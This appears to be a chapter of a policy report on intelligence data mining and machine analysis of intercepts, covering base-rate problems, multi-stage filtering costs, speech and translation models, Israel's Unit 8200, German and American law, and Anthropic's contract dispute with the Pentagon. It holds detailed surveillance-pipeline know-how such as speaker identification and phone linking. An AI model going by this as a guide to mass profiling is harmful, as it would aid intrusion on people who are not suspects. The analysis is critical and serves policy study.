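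### Flags as rankings

Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy research centre, replied to Jonas and Harper at the same Senate hearing in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Taipale wanted agencies to use flags only to decide whom to examine next, never as proof. On this view, a detector needs only to produce "lift", finding more targets than the same effort would find without it. Taipale cited a 1971 judgment in which an American court accepted a profile for spotting hijackers at airports, although only 6 per cent of the people the profile selected for a search were armed.

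A ranking avoids the need for a threshold. If an agency can check 500 phones a month, it can check the 500 with the highest scores. The results should be compared with those from investigators' ordinary leads, because investigators don't choose people at random. If 5 per cent of the leads from a pattern-based search are worth investigating, against 14 per cent of the FBI's ordinary assessments, the search does far better than random choice but still wastes agents' time.

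Ranking works better when people are already on a list for another reason. As Taipale pointed out, Jonas himself had written on his blog that data mining could help decide which of the hundreds of thousands of people with expired American visas to look at first. The authorities have to deal with that list anyway, so ranking it takes little extra work and brings nobody new under suspicion.

### Combining several stages

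Taipale's main technical reply was that real systems use several tests, whereas critics imagine one test applied once to everybody. Ted Senator, who had worked on such systems at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave an example with 3,000 targets among 300 million people. The first step narrows the search to a high-risk 5 per cent of the population, in which targets are ten times as common. That group has 15 million members, including 1,500 targets. If a test is right 99 per cent of the time, it flags 1,485 of the targets and about 150,000 other people. A second test that is right 99.9 per cent of the time then keeps nearly all of those targets and only about 150 of the others, so more than 90 per cent of the people on the final list are targets.

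The 1,500 targets outside the high-risk group never reach the first test. Ted Senator expected analysts to find many of them by following links from the people they had already found, and thought this would expose almost every group of reasonable size.

The calculation depends on the tests making independent mistakes. If the second test makes many of the same mistakes as the first, it might wrongly keep 10 per cent of the 150,000 instead of 0.1 per cent. The final list would then include 15,000 innocent people, and only 9 per cent of the people on it would be correctly identified. Zaidan's travel, contacts and calling habits, for example, all resembled a courier's because of his job, so further tests of his phone's behaviour would probably have repeated the error. A test that used different evidence, such as what he said in his calls or what he did for a living, could have corrected it.

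Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, simulated using links between people to correct errors in a first test. They invented 5,000 people in groups of five and made 2 per cent of the groups terrorist cells. Each person had four links to others, about half of them inside the group. The first test gave everyone an unreliable score, and a second step replaced it with the average score of that person and everyone linked to them. This usually lowered the scores of innocent people who had scored high, because their contacts tended to score low, while members of a real cell raised each other's averages. The second step gave better results than the first test alone at every threshold.

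This is good evidence that links help, but it does not show that searching a whole population would work. In the simulation, one person in 50 was a terrorist, which is closer to the proportion among a suspect's contacts than to the proportion in a whole country. If the first test could flag no more than one innocent person in 100,000, it would catch about 0.3 per cent of the terrorists. Averaging would probably raise that to only a few per cent.

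Jensen and colleagues listed other weaknesses in their method. It gives almost no help in finding a terrorist who acts alone. If members of an innocent group share the trait that misleads the first test, the second step could flag them all with more confidence. People who know about the system can also stop contacting one another or use false identities. Taipale replied that evasion leaves its own traces, as when British forces in Northern Ireland watched the side roads near a checkpoint for drivers who turned off. SKYNET's test for frequent SIM card changes relies on the same idea, though many people change SIM cards to get cheaper calls.

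The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Ted Senator agreed with Jonas and Harper, for the reasons they gave, that predictive data mining was unlikely to be useful as the first step in screening everyone. Jonas and Harper allowed an exception for data that already contain a high proportion of terrorists. The two sides still disagree about how an agency can assemble such data without starting from known suspects.

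### Learning from very few examples

Terrorist attacks are too rare to provide enough examples, so Taipale proposed looking for the steps that come before them. Identity theft, illegal weapons purchases and suspicious money transfers are common enough to learn from, but most people who take these steps are ordinary criminals. Suppose 20,000 people buy false papers in a year and 50 of them are terrorists. A perfect detector of false papers would raise the share of terrorists from 1 in 100,000 in the population to 1 in 400 among the people flagged, so nearly all of those flagged would still not be terrorists. A second clue, such as money from a known militant group, could raise the share to a useful level, but the search would then depend on a link to a known suspect.

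Agencies can also invent examples. In a red team, experts play the attackers and plan plots, giving software patterns to look for. Taipale argued that these teams can draw on real manuals and past attacks, and Ted Senator suggested recombining parts of known plots into new ones. Software trained this way finds the attacks its designers imagined. It could be useful for catching a copycat, but nobody can tell from invented examples how many real plots it would miss.

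Newer methods for finding rare cases make better use of experts' time. Software sorts the ordinary cases, which are the vast majority, and sends an expert only cases that seem unusual or hard to classify. The expert's answers become training examples, and the cycle repeats. If SKYNET's analysts had checked 500 phones in each round and 5 per cent had belonged to couriers, four rounds would have increased their examples of couriers from seven to more than 100. This would have made both the training and the test much more reliable.

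However, the experts would mostly see cases resembling the examples the software was trained on. If some couriers sent messages through relatives and never travelled, they would score low in every round, and the analysts would never learn that the software was missing them. Models trained on large amounts of general text need fewer examples, but they help mainly where an agency can read the content of a message.

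### Targets that are easier to learn

Both of Jonas and Harper's objections are much weaker for some other targets, most clearly malware. When GCHQ searched its bulk data for a criminal gang's software, it had a copy of that software, and one program can infect thousands of machines that all behave alike. Suppose one computer in 1,000 on a network is infected. With the detector from the earlier example, which has 99 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, about half of the alarms would be correct. A false alarm would take a technician about an hour to check, and nobody would fall under suspicion of a crime.

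Mass campaigns of spam or propaganda are also easier to detect, because their authors send similar material many times. Software can look for logos and faces that appear in earlier videos, for example. The company ASI claimed in 2018 that its software could recognise 94 per cent of Islamic State videos with a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per cent. Even with that accuracy, most flags would be wrong if the videos were very rare. If one video in 10,000 were Islamic State propaganda, about 65 per cent of flags would be right, but if one in a million were, only about 2 per cent would be.

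An army or a foreign ministry uses the same offices, equipment and routines for years, so an agency can collect thousands of examples of its communications. Analysts can guess which unit uses a transmitter and check the guess against later movements or other intelligence. A detector may stop working when the army changes its equipment, but analysts will usually notice because the number of matches will suddenly fall.

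## Machine learning for transcribing, translating, ranking and reading intercepts

SKYNET scored phones from metadata alone. Software can now also process speech and text that an agency can decrypt, for far less than it costs to employ a reader. Long before this was possible, the NSA spent more than $1 billion seeking a technical solution to its unread data.

### ThinThread and Trailblazer

In the late 1990s a small team at the NSA built ThinThread, a prototype that analysed intercepted data and had built-in privacy protections for Americans. One of its designers, Binney, later urged Britain's Parliament to make agencies filter early. Hayden, then the director, preferred a much larger project called Trailblazer. He signed its charter in March 2000, and the agency expected a first working version in 2009.

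Binney and two colleagues retired in October 2001. According to the Cato Institute, they and a congressional staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in September 2002, alleging waste, fraud and abuse. The complaint led to a classified audit, the inspector general's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). Censors blacked out most of the findings in the copy released in 2011.

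Two of the audit's main conclusions survive as quotations. Government Executive's *A Whistleblowing Precedent* (2011) quotes the auditors' view that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the internet data available to its analysts. The auditors also thought the agency might be building a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more, according to *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* by POGO, the watchdog group that obtained the audit. The claim that Trailblazer had "wasted" money came from the complaint, and the auditors told the NSA they had used the word only to describe the allegation.

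The NSA disputed much of this. It rejected two of the six recommendations, accepted the other four only in part, and said that the world's leading experts had assessed the situation. Many of the auditors' interviewees asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from management.

The audit does not clearly endorse ThinThread either. A test team examined the prototype in March 2002 and found that its developers were working well with the site trying it out. But ThinThread had no user manual or written goals, and a single person handled users' requests for changes. It also had no specifications to test against, so the team saw "no way to determine" whether it had succeeded or failed. emptywheel's *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer* points out that the censors left these criticisms visible but removed their context, so the public copy may make ThinThread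 look worse than the full audit did.

Hayden told the Senate in 2005 that Trailblazer was several hundred million dollars over budget and years late, and the NSA closed it in 2006. Those problems do not prove that the smaller system, ThinThread, would have done better. Comparing the two would require knowing how many useful messages each found in the same traffic, and the test team's remark suggests that nobody could have supplied that figure for ThinThread.

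### From speech to readable text

Speech recognition software cuts a recording into slices lasting a few hundredths of a second. A neural network then works out the most likely string of letters, relying partly on which sequences are common in the language. The network learns mostly from recordings that people have transcribed, and few languages have many of those.

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes speech recognition software from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before. Its developers had more than 50 hours of transcribed speech for 249 languages, 10 to 50 hours for 881, and less than 10 hours for 549. They measured the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra letters as a share of the correct transcript. The rate was below 10 per cent for about nine in ten of the languages with at least 10 hours of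 speech, or roughly 1,000 languages.

A transcript with one letter in ten wrong usually shows what a conversation is about, but it misspells many names. If the errors fall at random, the software gets a five-letter name entirely right 59 per cent of the time. If a speaker says the name three times, the software has a 93 per cent chance of getting it right at least once. A search that tolerates one wrong letter would catch 92 per cent of single mentions, though it would also match many unrelated words. Accuracy on real names is probably lower than these figures, because most names are rare in the training recordings.

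Intercepted calls are also harder to transcribe than test recordings, which mostly come from people who agreed to speak into a microphone. Callers interrupt each other, mix languages and phone from moving cars. Older telephone networks cut off the high frequencies that distinguish an "s" from an "f". No agency publishes its software's error rate on such calls, so Meta's results are best treated as an upper limit on accuracy.

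An agency can narrow the gap by making its own training data. If transcribing one hour of speech takes eight hours, one linguist could transcribe 50 hours of intercepts in ten weeks. That would move a language from the group with the least data to the group with the most. An agency with two speakers of a rare dialect and thousands of unheard calls may do best to have one of the speakers produce training data.

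Translation software learns from texts that exist in two languages and from large amounts of text in each. Researchers usually score it by comparing its output with a human translation, but the average score can hide the errors that matter most in intercepts. If the software drops the "not" from "he is not coming on Friday", it gets five of the six words right but reverses the meaning.

Dialects are a further problem because people speak them more than they write them. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025) reports that Israel's Unit 8200 set up a team to study language models when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the leader of the project that followed, said in a public lecture that the models of the time could handle formal Arabic but not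 dialects. Models have improved a great deal since then, but written dialect is still scarce.

Transcription and translation help with messages that an agency has collected and nobody has read, but even a perfect translation can be ambiguous. The day before 9/11, the NSA intercepted the message "the match begins tomorrow". Only someone who knew the speakers could tell whether they meant a football match.

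Software might catch some code words by checking them against other facts. If two men discuss a wedding every day for a month, and nothing else in their calls or their relatives' calls mentions a bride, a model that processes all those calls together could flag the mismatch, but one that processes each call separately could not. There appear to be no public measurements of how well any system does this on real intercepts. They would be hard to produce, because researchers would need many coded conversations with confirmed meanings.

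### Finding the person behind a voice or a phone

Speaker identification reduces a recording to a few hundred numbers that describe the voice. Two recordings of the same person should give similar numbers, and an analyst sets how similar they must be to count as a match. This could help an agency find a target who has thrown away a phone, since the target's voice stays the same.

Speaker recognition works much better for checking one voice than for searching a whole network. If an analyst already suspects that a caller is a particular man, a false match rate of one in 1,000 comparisons is tolerable. But if an agency compared both speakers in five million calls a day with a list of 1,000 wanted people, it would make ten billion comparisons. The same rate would then produce ten million false matches a day, an average of one per speaker. Even a rate of one in a million would produce 10,000.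 The agency would have to limit the search first, for example to calls from one district in the week after the target's old phone went silent.

Software can also link two identifiers to one person through metadata alone, by comparing each identifier's contacts, movements and hours of activity. This automates the search for a target's new phone that the National Academies committee described. If people in a city activate 50,000 phones in the month after a target's phone goes dead, a test of shared contacts that wrongly matches one phone in 1,000 would leave the right phone among about 50 wrong ones. Adding a test of travel patterns that wrongly matches one phone in 100 would cut the list to the right phone and perhaps one other, provided the two tests make unrelated errors.

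The errors are often related, though. A wife may phone the same relatives as her husband and sleep at the same address, so both tests would confuse her phone with his. Stellar Wind's false leads included customers who shared one shop's telephone, and software could merge them into a single busy caller. A voice match would help because it uses different evidence.

Both techniques mainly help an agency recognise important material it already holds. They can also point to a phone it should start monitoring, which lets it collect communications it would otherwise miss.

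### Ranking and summarising

A language model can estimate what a message is about, whereas a keyword filter can only test whether a word is present. This makes language models useful for the kind of search that overwhelmed Germany's BND. In 2012 the BND's arms search matched 849,497 messages, of which 107 were relevant. Language models process text in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. If each message had 1,000 tokens, a small model costing $0.10 per million tokens could score all of them for relevance for about $85.

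If the model kept 95 per cent of the relevant messages and rejected 99 per cent of the rest, staff would have about 8,600 messages to check, 102 of them relevant. Precision would rise from 0.013 per cent to 1.2 per cent. At five seconds per message, checking time would fall from nearly 1,200 hours to 12.

The BND would then know slightly less, having lost five relevant messages. It would benefit only if it used the saved time well, for example to run broader searches. An agency that no longer worries about irrelevant results can search for a machine part under twenty names instead of three, and may find a buyer whom its old terms missed. Better ranking is therefore likely to increase how much an agency collects, which has its own drawbacks.

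An agency can train a ranking model on its analysts' past choices, but the model will tend to repeat their blind spots. If analysts at Unit 8200 had always skipped the messages of junior Hamas fighters, a model trained on their choices would have ranked those messages last.

Summarising comes later, when somebody has to absorb 300 messages about one person before a meeting. Models write fluent summaries, and the errors that matter are facts they leave out and facts they invent. An analyst can check for invented facts if the software links every sentence to the message behind it. Omissions are harder to catch because the analyst would have to read the original messages to find them. They also accumulate when summaries are themselves summarised. If each of three rounds keeps 95 per cent of the important details, the final summary contains about 86 per cent. The lost details could include a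 source's doubts or a date that contradicts the main account.

### Answering questions over a store

A language model cannot process a whole intelligence store at once, so developers add a search step that finds the passages most relevant to a question and gives the model only those. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

The best recent measurements on a similarly structured task come from computer security. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for investigating attacks on computer networks, where a single incident can leave millions of log entries. A fixed set of queries extracts suspicious events, and the software counts and groups them into short summaries. It converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, such as which computer was infected,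 the software picks the summaries closest in meaning, and a language model answers from them and cites its evidence.

They tested the system on 17 malware incidents and measured its recall.

| Model | Where it runs | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Supplier's cloud | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Supplier's cloud | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | User's own computers | 81% |
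| Cisco Foundation-Sec (8 billion parameters) | User's own computers | 71% |

DeepSeek V3 cost a fifteenth as much per analysis as Claude Sonnet 4. The third row is the most relevant to an intelligence agency, which may be unwilling to send secret material to a supplier. All four models are old, and an agency could now run much better ones on its own computers. The Cisco model, which was specially trained on security material, did worst, but it was also far smaller than Llama.

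The search step mattered as much as the choice of model. When Cadet and colleagues gave a model the logs without the search step, the data did not fit and the model missed all of the attackers' servers. When they gave it only the alerts from an intrusion detector, it could not tell which user's account the attackers had used, because that information was in other logs. An agency that keeps its phone, email and informant records in separate systems should expect the same kind of gap.

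These scores probably overstate how well such a system would do on intercepts. The researchers developed the queries for the kinds of attack they tested, and checked them against known attacks. Every test incident contained an attack, so the system was never tested on a network where nothing was wrong. Intercepted conversations also lack the fixed format of log entries, and people often hint or joke.

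The method could still have matched the "Jericho Wall" plan to its earlier version if the software had access to both. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, told +972 Magazine that an officer could ask such a system whether two people had ever met. A "yes" with a recording attached would be valuable, but the system may answer "no" only because the agency never intercepted the call in which they arranged to meet.

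### What it costs to read everything

Suppose an agency can read a billion short messages a day, each 100 tokens long. At $0.10 per million tokens, a small model could read all 100 billion tokens for $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Attaching 300 tokens of instructions to every message would raise the cost to $40,000 a day, while including them once per 100 messages would raise it to only $10,300. Languages that are rare in the training data usually need more tokens for the same sentence, so a billion messages in Pashto might cost two or three times as much as in English.

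Speech costs more to process than text because software has to transcribe it first. At $0.003 a minute, transcribing five million three-minute calls a day would cost $45,000, and having a model read the transcripts would add about $300. Listening to the same calls once would take more than 31,000 people working eight-hour days.

The model can therefore read the messages cheaply, but having analysts check what it flags is expensive. If it flags 0.1 per cent of the billion messages, it produces a million flags a day. At two minutes each, analysts would need about 33,000 hours a day to check them, the work of more than 4,000 people. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the agency would have to employ about 6,900. If an analyst's day costs $1,000, checking would cost $1.5 billion a year, roughly 400 times as much as the reading.

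The solution is to have better models do most of the checking. In the next example, 1,000 of the day's billion messages are useful, and three models filter them in turn. Each model keeps 90 per cent of the useful messages that reach it. The first wrongly keeps 0.1 per cent of the useless ones, the second 1 per cent and the third 5 per cent, because the remaining messages are harder to classify at each stage.

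| Stage | Messages read | Model cost per day | Useful messages kept | Useless messages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model reads 100 tokens of each message, at $0.10 per million | 1 billion | $10,000 | 900 | 1 million |
| Larger model rereads flagged messages in context, 2,000 tokens each, at $3 per million | 1 million | $6,000 | 810 | 10,000 |
| Strongest model investigates what remains, 100,000 tokens each, at $5 per million | 10,800 | $5,400 | 729 | 500 |

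Analysts now receive about 1,230 messages a day, more than half of them useful. They can spend 15 minutes on each message instead of two, and the agency needs 38 analysts on duty instead of 4,000. The models cost about $21,400 a day and the analysts $38,400, so each useful message costs about $82.

The chain loses 271 of the 1,000 useful messages. Most of the loss is hard to see, because nobody reads what a model rejects. The first stage deserves the most care, because the small model may discard a coded message that looks like small talk. The strongest model would have seen the whole conversation and might have easily recognized the message.

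An agency could miss fewer useful messages by loosening the first filter. If the small model kept 99 per cent of the useful messages and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, the later models would have ten times as much text to process. The final list would contain 802 useful messages a day, 73 more than before, and about 5,000 useless ones. The extra computing and staff time would cost about $242,000 a day, or $3,300 for each additional useful message. That expense may be justified in a hostage search, but wasted if the extra messages mostly repeat the first 729.

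The calculation depends on the error rates, which are invented. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the second might wrongly keep 10 per cent of the useless messages and the third 20 per cent. Analysts would then receive about 20,000 useless messages a day, and nearly 650 people would need to be on duty. Models from the same supplier, trained on much the same text, are likely to misread the same slang. Rereading a message with more context, or with evidence from another source, is a better check than running it through a second, similar model.

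### Unit 8200

The most detailed public account of an agency using these tools concerns Israel. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) summarises a *Guardian* report that Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its technology in September 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, the unit had broken Microsoft's terms of service by storing recordings in the company's Azure cloud. The surveillance system collected millions of Palestinian civilians' calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank.

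Unit 8200 was also using the calls to train its own large language model. OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to its model for an internal system, but after the war began in October 2023, reservists who worked on such models at technology companies joined the unit. Sayedoff said the unit wanted all the Arabic data the state had ever held. One source told +972 Magazine that the unit had used 100 billion words, partly from surveillance. That is plausible given the reported volume of calls. At 150 words a minute, five million three-minute calls a day would supply 100 billion words in about six weeks.

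The everyday calls had no intelligence value, but they were useful for training because a model learns a dialect from ordinary conversation. This gives an agency a new reason to keep material about people who are not targets. This reason does not justify collecting that material indefinitely, because a model needs a large sample of a dialect, not every call.

In March 2025 nobody outside the unit knew whether it had started using the large model. Smaller models were already transcribing calls, translating them into Hebrew and sorting them. Intelligence sources said these models let commanders in the West Bank read intercepts without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres. Two of the sources said the army used the models to identify Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One said the army had also used language models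 to predict who might throw stones during its raids.

The sources also said that the tools had greatly increased the number of arrests, but an increase in arrests is weak evidence that the models were right. One source described a commander who might want 100 arrests a month in his area. He would meet that quota whether his list was 5 per cent correct or 95 per cent. Many arrests also never lead to a court hearing that could test the evidence, because Israel can hold Palestinians for renewable six-month terms without charge or trial. The army told the reporters that professionals rigorously oversee its use of technology to ensure maximum accuracy, but gave no figures.

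Most of this account comes from anonymous sources, though Sayedoff confirmed the project and its ambition in a public lecture. He recalled the initial hope that software would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be". The published evidence shows that a signals agency can now routinely transcribe and translate a population's calls, but not that any of the unit's models has done what he described.

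Other agencies have disclosed less. The CIA has developed a tool similar to ChatGPT for analysing public information, and British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models. Former British and American security officials told the reporters that Israel was taking greater risks than either country in using such systems for analysis.

### Unread signals, missing signals and old news

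The case for these tools is strongest where a backlog exists. At 1,000 tokens an item, a small model could read all 4.85 million items that MI5's staff left unviewed in the PRESTON study for about $485, and a model thirty times as expensive could do it for under $15,000. An agency whose staff can open only 3 per cent of items can now have a model read all of them before staff choose which to open.

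The benefit shrinks at each later step. In the earlier example, an agency collected 600 of 1,000 useful messages in readable form, staff read 180, and somebody acted on 45. If software brought 540 of the 600 to analysts' attention, and analysts and investigators kept up, the number acted on would triple to 135. If other sources would have supplied half of the additional 90 in time, the real gain would be 45. If they would have supplied nine in ten, which is possible for an agency whose police colleagues already have subpoenas and informants, the real gain would be nine.

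The American phone records belong at the lower end of that range, because they mostly duplicated what the FBI already had. A model might have saved agents some time by recognising the duplicates, if the NSA had let it compare each tip with the FBI's files.

Software cannot read a message that nobody intercepted. Machine transcription might lead an agency to monitor more people, but only if a shortage of listeners had held it back. If Unit 8200's commanders thought the lower ranks of Hamas were unimportant, the software would have made no difference until someone changed the target list. Even then, more transcripts might have given officers more reassuring small talk as well as more warnings.

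Reading more intercepts also produces more alarms. Software that doubled the number of vague warnings the NSA translated in the summer of 2001 would also have doubled the number that came to nothing, unless it could tell the real warnings from the false ones. It could do that only if the messages gave details such as a place, a name or a method.

The largest gains are therefore likely in foreign cases like the Afghan kidnapping, where an agency has few other sources and much of the speech it collects is in languages few staff understand. They are probably smallest in domestic counterterrorism, where most of the useful facts already reach the police in other ways.

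Cheap reading also makes early filtering more practical, an approach that Binney favoured and Liberty proposed to Anderson. A model could read each unencrypted message as it crossed the cable and store only the relevant ones, whereas a keyword list would let through thousands of harmless ones. Reading a billion messages a day would cost $10,000, so cost is no longer an obstacle, although running the model fast enough at every cable might be. Filtering this way would shrink the store and preserve much of its value for current threats. But the model could judge a message only by what was known on the day it passed, so it would discard the call from Lyon to a bomb-maker whom nobody yet suspected.

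## What automated analysis adds to the cost

Before software could read messages, a shortage of analysts protected people's privacy by accident. An agency might hold millions of messages, but its staff could open only a small fraction, as when MI5's staff left 97 per cent of the PRESTON material unviewed. A model that reads everything for a few thousand dollars a day removes that protection. The same model could also discard irrelevant messages that a person would once have had to read, so automated analysis can either increase or reduce intrusion.

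### From scarce analysts to cheap profiles

An analyst who costs $1,000 a day and takes two days to read a year of one person's messages produces a profile for $2,000. If the person exchanges 10,000 short messages a year, a model would need to read about one million tokens, which costs between ten cents and three dollars depending on the model. Profiling everyone in a country of 50 million people would cost $100 billion with analysts and between $5 million and $150 million with models.

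Cheap automated reading also gives an agency a reason to keep more messages for longer. An old message is nearly worthless if nobody has time to open it, but a model can reread a year's messages, collected at a billion a day, for about $3.65 million whenever a new question comes up. Keeping more messages raises the expected harm from a theft.

Cheaper profiles also change who gets examined. An analyst who must spend $2,000 on a profile needs a reason to pick someone, usually a link to a suspect, but at $3 the agency can profile everybody and look for reasons to suspect them afterwards. This brings back the base-rate problem of pattern-based search. Automated analysis can also reveal more about each person, because a model that processes a year of someone's messages may infer an illness, a debt or an affair from remarks that reveal little individually.

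This argument assumes that a lack of staff held agencies back. If a law or a court order was the limit, automated reading changes much less. The MI5 papers support the assumption, since officials complained that they could collect far more than they could use. Unit 8200's use of models to pick out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation also supports it, though people under military occupation are among those with the least legal protection from an agency.

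### Does it matter if only a machine reads it?

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gave the standard defense of automated sifting in *The Washington Post* in 2005. He wrote that it does not invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being, and that it keeps most private data from reaching an intelligence officer.

The German figures show how strong this reply can be. Without a model, BND staff in 2012 would have had to check about 7,900 messages to find each relevant one in the arms search. With the hypothetical model from the last section, which passes on 8,600 messages, 102 of them relevant, they would check about 84. But if the BND widened its search until staff were checking as many messages as before, the model would have to sift about 84 million hits instead of 849,497. Staff would read about as many irrelevant messages as before and find far more relevant ones,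 but the model would scan about a hundred times as many people's mail.

How much a machine's reading intrudes also depends on what it leaves behind.

| What the software does with an irrelevant message | What stays in the files | What staff could learn later |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it for a word or number, then deletes it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Estimates its relevance, then deletes both message and estimate | Nothing | Nothing |
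| Deletes the message but adds to a score for the sender | A number attached to a person | That the person looked suspicious, without the evidence |
| Transcribes, summarises and stores it | Searchable text | Nearly everything the person said |

Posner's reply works well for the top two rows. The third row is worse than storage in one respect, because nobody can check a score once the messages behind it are gone. The reply also does not address self-censorship. Readers who avoided Wikipedia's terrorism articles after June 2013 did not know whether a person or a program might notice them, and probably few would have been reassured to learn it was a program.

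A 2020 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, commissioned by GCHQ, set out two views: automated analysis might reduce intrusion because people see less personal data, or it might add to it because agencies process material they would once have left alone for lack of staff. In 2023 Ardi Janjeva, Muffy Calder and Marion Oswald proposed a framework for the Alan Turing Institute under which officials consider factors such as the data a tool draws on, how far people inspect its results and how the agency stores them. The questions are useful, but they have no common scale, so two officials could answer them all alike and still disagree about whether the tool is proportionate.

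### Machine scanning in German and American law

Article 10 of the German constitution protects the secrecy of telecommunications. In 1999 the Federal Constitutional Court held that capturing a message already interferes with this right, because it makes the message available for comparison with search terms. The court exempted domestic calls that the equipment picks up only for technical reasons and deletes at once without trace. The exemption does not cover messages that the BND captured for testing and then discarded.

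The court has since extended this reasoning. In 2018 it held that automatic number-plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver who passes, even if the system finds no match and deletes the number immediately. In 2023, ruling on police software in Hesse and Hamburg, it treated the analysis of data the police already held as a separate interference, since software can produce new knowledge about people. Such interference can be lawful, but the state must have a clear law, a proportionate purpose and independent supervision, even before anyone reads the data.

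American law puts most of its controls later, on whom an agency targets and who may search the results. The Defense Department's general rules of 1982 counted electronic data as collected only when someone had processed them into intelligible form. The 2016 rules count information as collected on receipt, but exclude anything that only passes momentarily through a computer. A message that a filter discards within seconds would probably not count as collected under either definition. A machine transcript arguably would count, even under the older rule, because transcription turns a recorded call into intelligible, searchable text.

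American courts have not settled whether such scanning is a "search" under the constitution. Its defenders can point to Supreme Court rulings of 1983 and 2005 that a trained dog sniffing luggage or a car for drugs does not conduct a search, because the sniff reveals only contraband. The comparison is reasonable for software that detects known malware, but it fails for a model that detects anger at a government or sympathy with a militant group, because both are usually legal. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the NSA's scanning of internet cables, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2021 on grounds of state secrecy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

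### The German ruling of 2024 and the new law

In 2015 parliament amended the G 10 law to let the BND search traffic between Germany and other countries for signs of cyberattacks. The Constitutional Court declared the provision incompatible with Article 10 in October 2024 (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig*, 2024). The court thought the power intruded far more than the interception it had considered in 1999, because people now do much more electronically. It also noted that the agencies' methods of analysis had advanced.

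They did not object to such searches in principle. In their view, a cyberattack on essential systems can be as dangerous as an armed attack, and the public interest in detecting one is correspondingly great. They found fault with three safeguards: the separation of purely domestic traffic, the protection of the most intimate part of private life, and independent supervision.

The court let the provision stand until a new law replaced it, or until 31 December 2026 at the latest, but set conditions. The BND must use automatic filters, as far as technically possible, to remove and delete purely domestic traffic, and must immediately delete any the filters miss. It may no longer use search terms that touch on intimate matters, even against foreigners abroad. It must also keep its logs longer where they might matter for notifying someone or for a court case, instead of deleting them at the end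 of the following year.

None of these conditions concerns yield, although the BND's cyber search had found nothing relevant in 2016 and the agency had later stopped it. German proportionality law requires a measure to be suitable, but this means only that it could help, which is much easier to show than that it has helped.

The deadline was one reason for the wider reform that parliament passed on 13 November 2026, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). The other reasons were Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations, and dependence on foreign agencies, which had supplied the decisive tip in several foiled attacks. Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) records 308 votes for the bill, 190 against and 71 abstentions. Among other things, the bill lets the domestic intelligence service use AI to analyse data and compare faces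 with images on the internet.

The closest published criticism of the BND's part of the bill concerns the 707-page July draft, which the government gave outsiders ten days to comment on. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so some of the objections may no longer apply. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, a legal opinion for the civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, Schantz (2026) welcomed the cut in the share of traffic the BND may monitor, from 30 to 15 per cent, but thought it had no practical effect. The limit applies to the capacity of the networks, and even Germany's largest internet exchange normally uses no more than 15 per cent of its capacity. If a cable can carry 100 units and carries 15, the BND could take all 15 and stay within the limit.

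A loose legal limit did less harm when staff time restricted how many hits an agency could read, as it did at the BND during the flood of spam in 2010. If software reads the hits, the legal limit becomes the main constraint.

The draft also allowed self-learning systems to build personality profiles and assess how dangerous people are. Schantz found few safeguards beyond spot checks, no special review by the oversight council, and no clear rule on which data the systems could combine or learn from. For defence against cyberattacks, the draft let software decide by itself whether an attack was under way and block or delete data in response. The government argued that this was technically necessary, presumably because a human decision would come too late. Schantz replied that the hardest question is who is behind an attack, and that an attacker may be working through a hospital's computers.

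Supervision moves to the Unabhängiger Kontrollrat, the body that already oversees the BND's interception of foreigners abroad. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, told parliament that this would strengthen control, according to Hausding (2026), in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*. Schantz regretted that the federal data protection commissioner would lose her role, because her office had the technical expertise. That is a serious loss for judging a self-learning model, since a lawyer can check that an order exists but not whether the model treats a dialect as a threat.

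### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set limits in its $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the company would help the armed forces but refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and killing without a human decision. The Pentagon demanded that it allow every lawful use. When Anthropic would not agree, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

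On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the label did not rest on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism during the negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The ruling permanently blocked the measures. It also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) pointed out.

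The Pentagon's demand has a respectable argument behind it. Elected officials and courts are supposed to decide what the armed forces may do, and a company that writes its own limits into a contract is making policy without a mandate. An officer also needs to know that a tool will not refuse a request in the middle of an operation.

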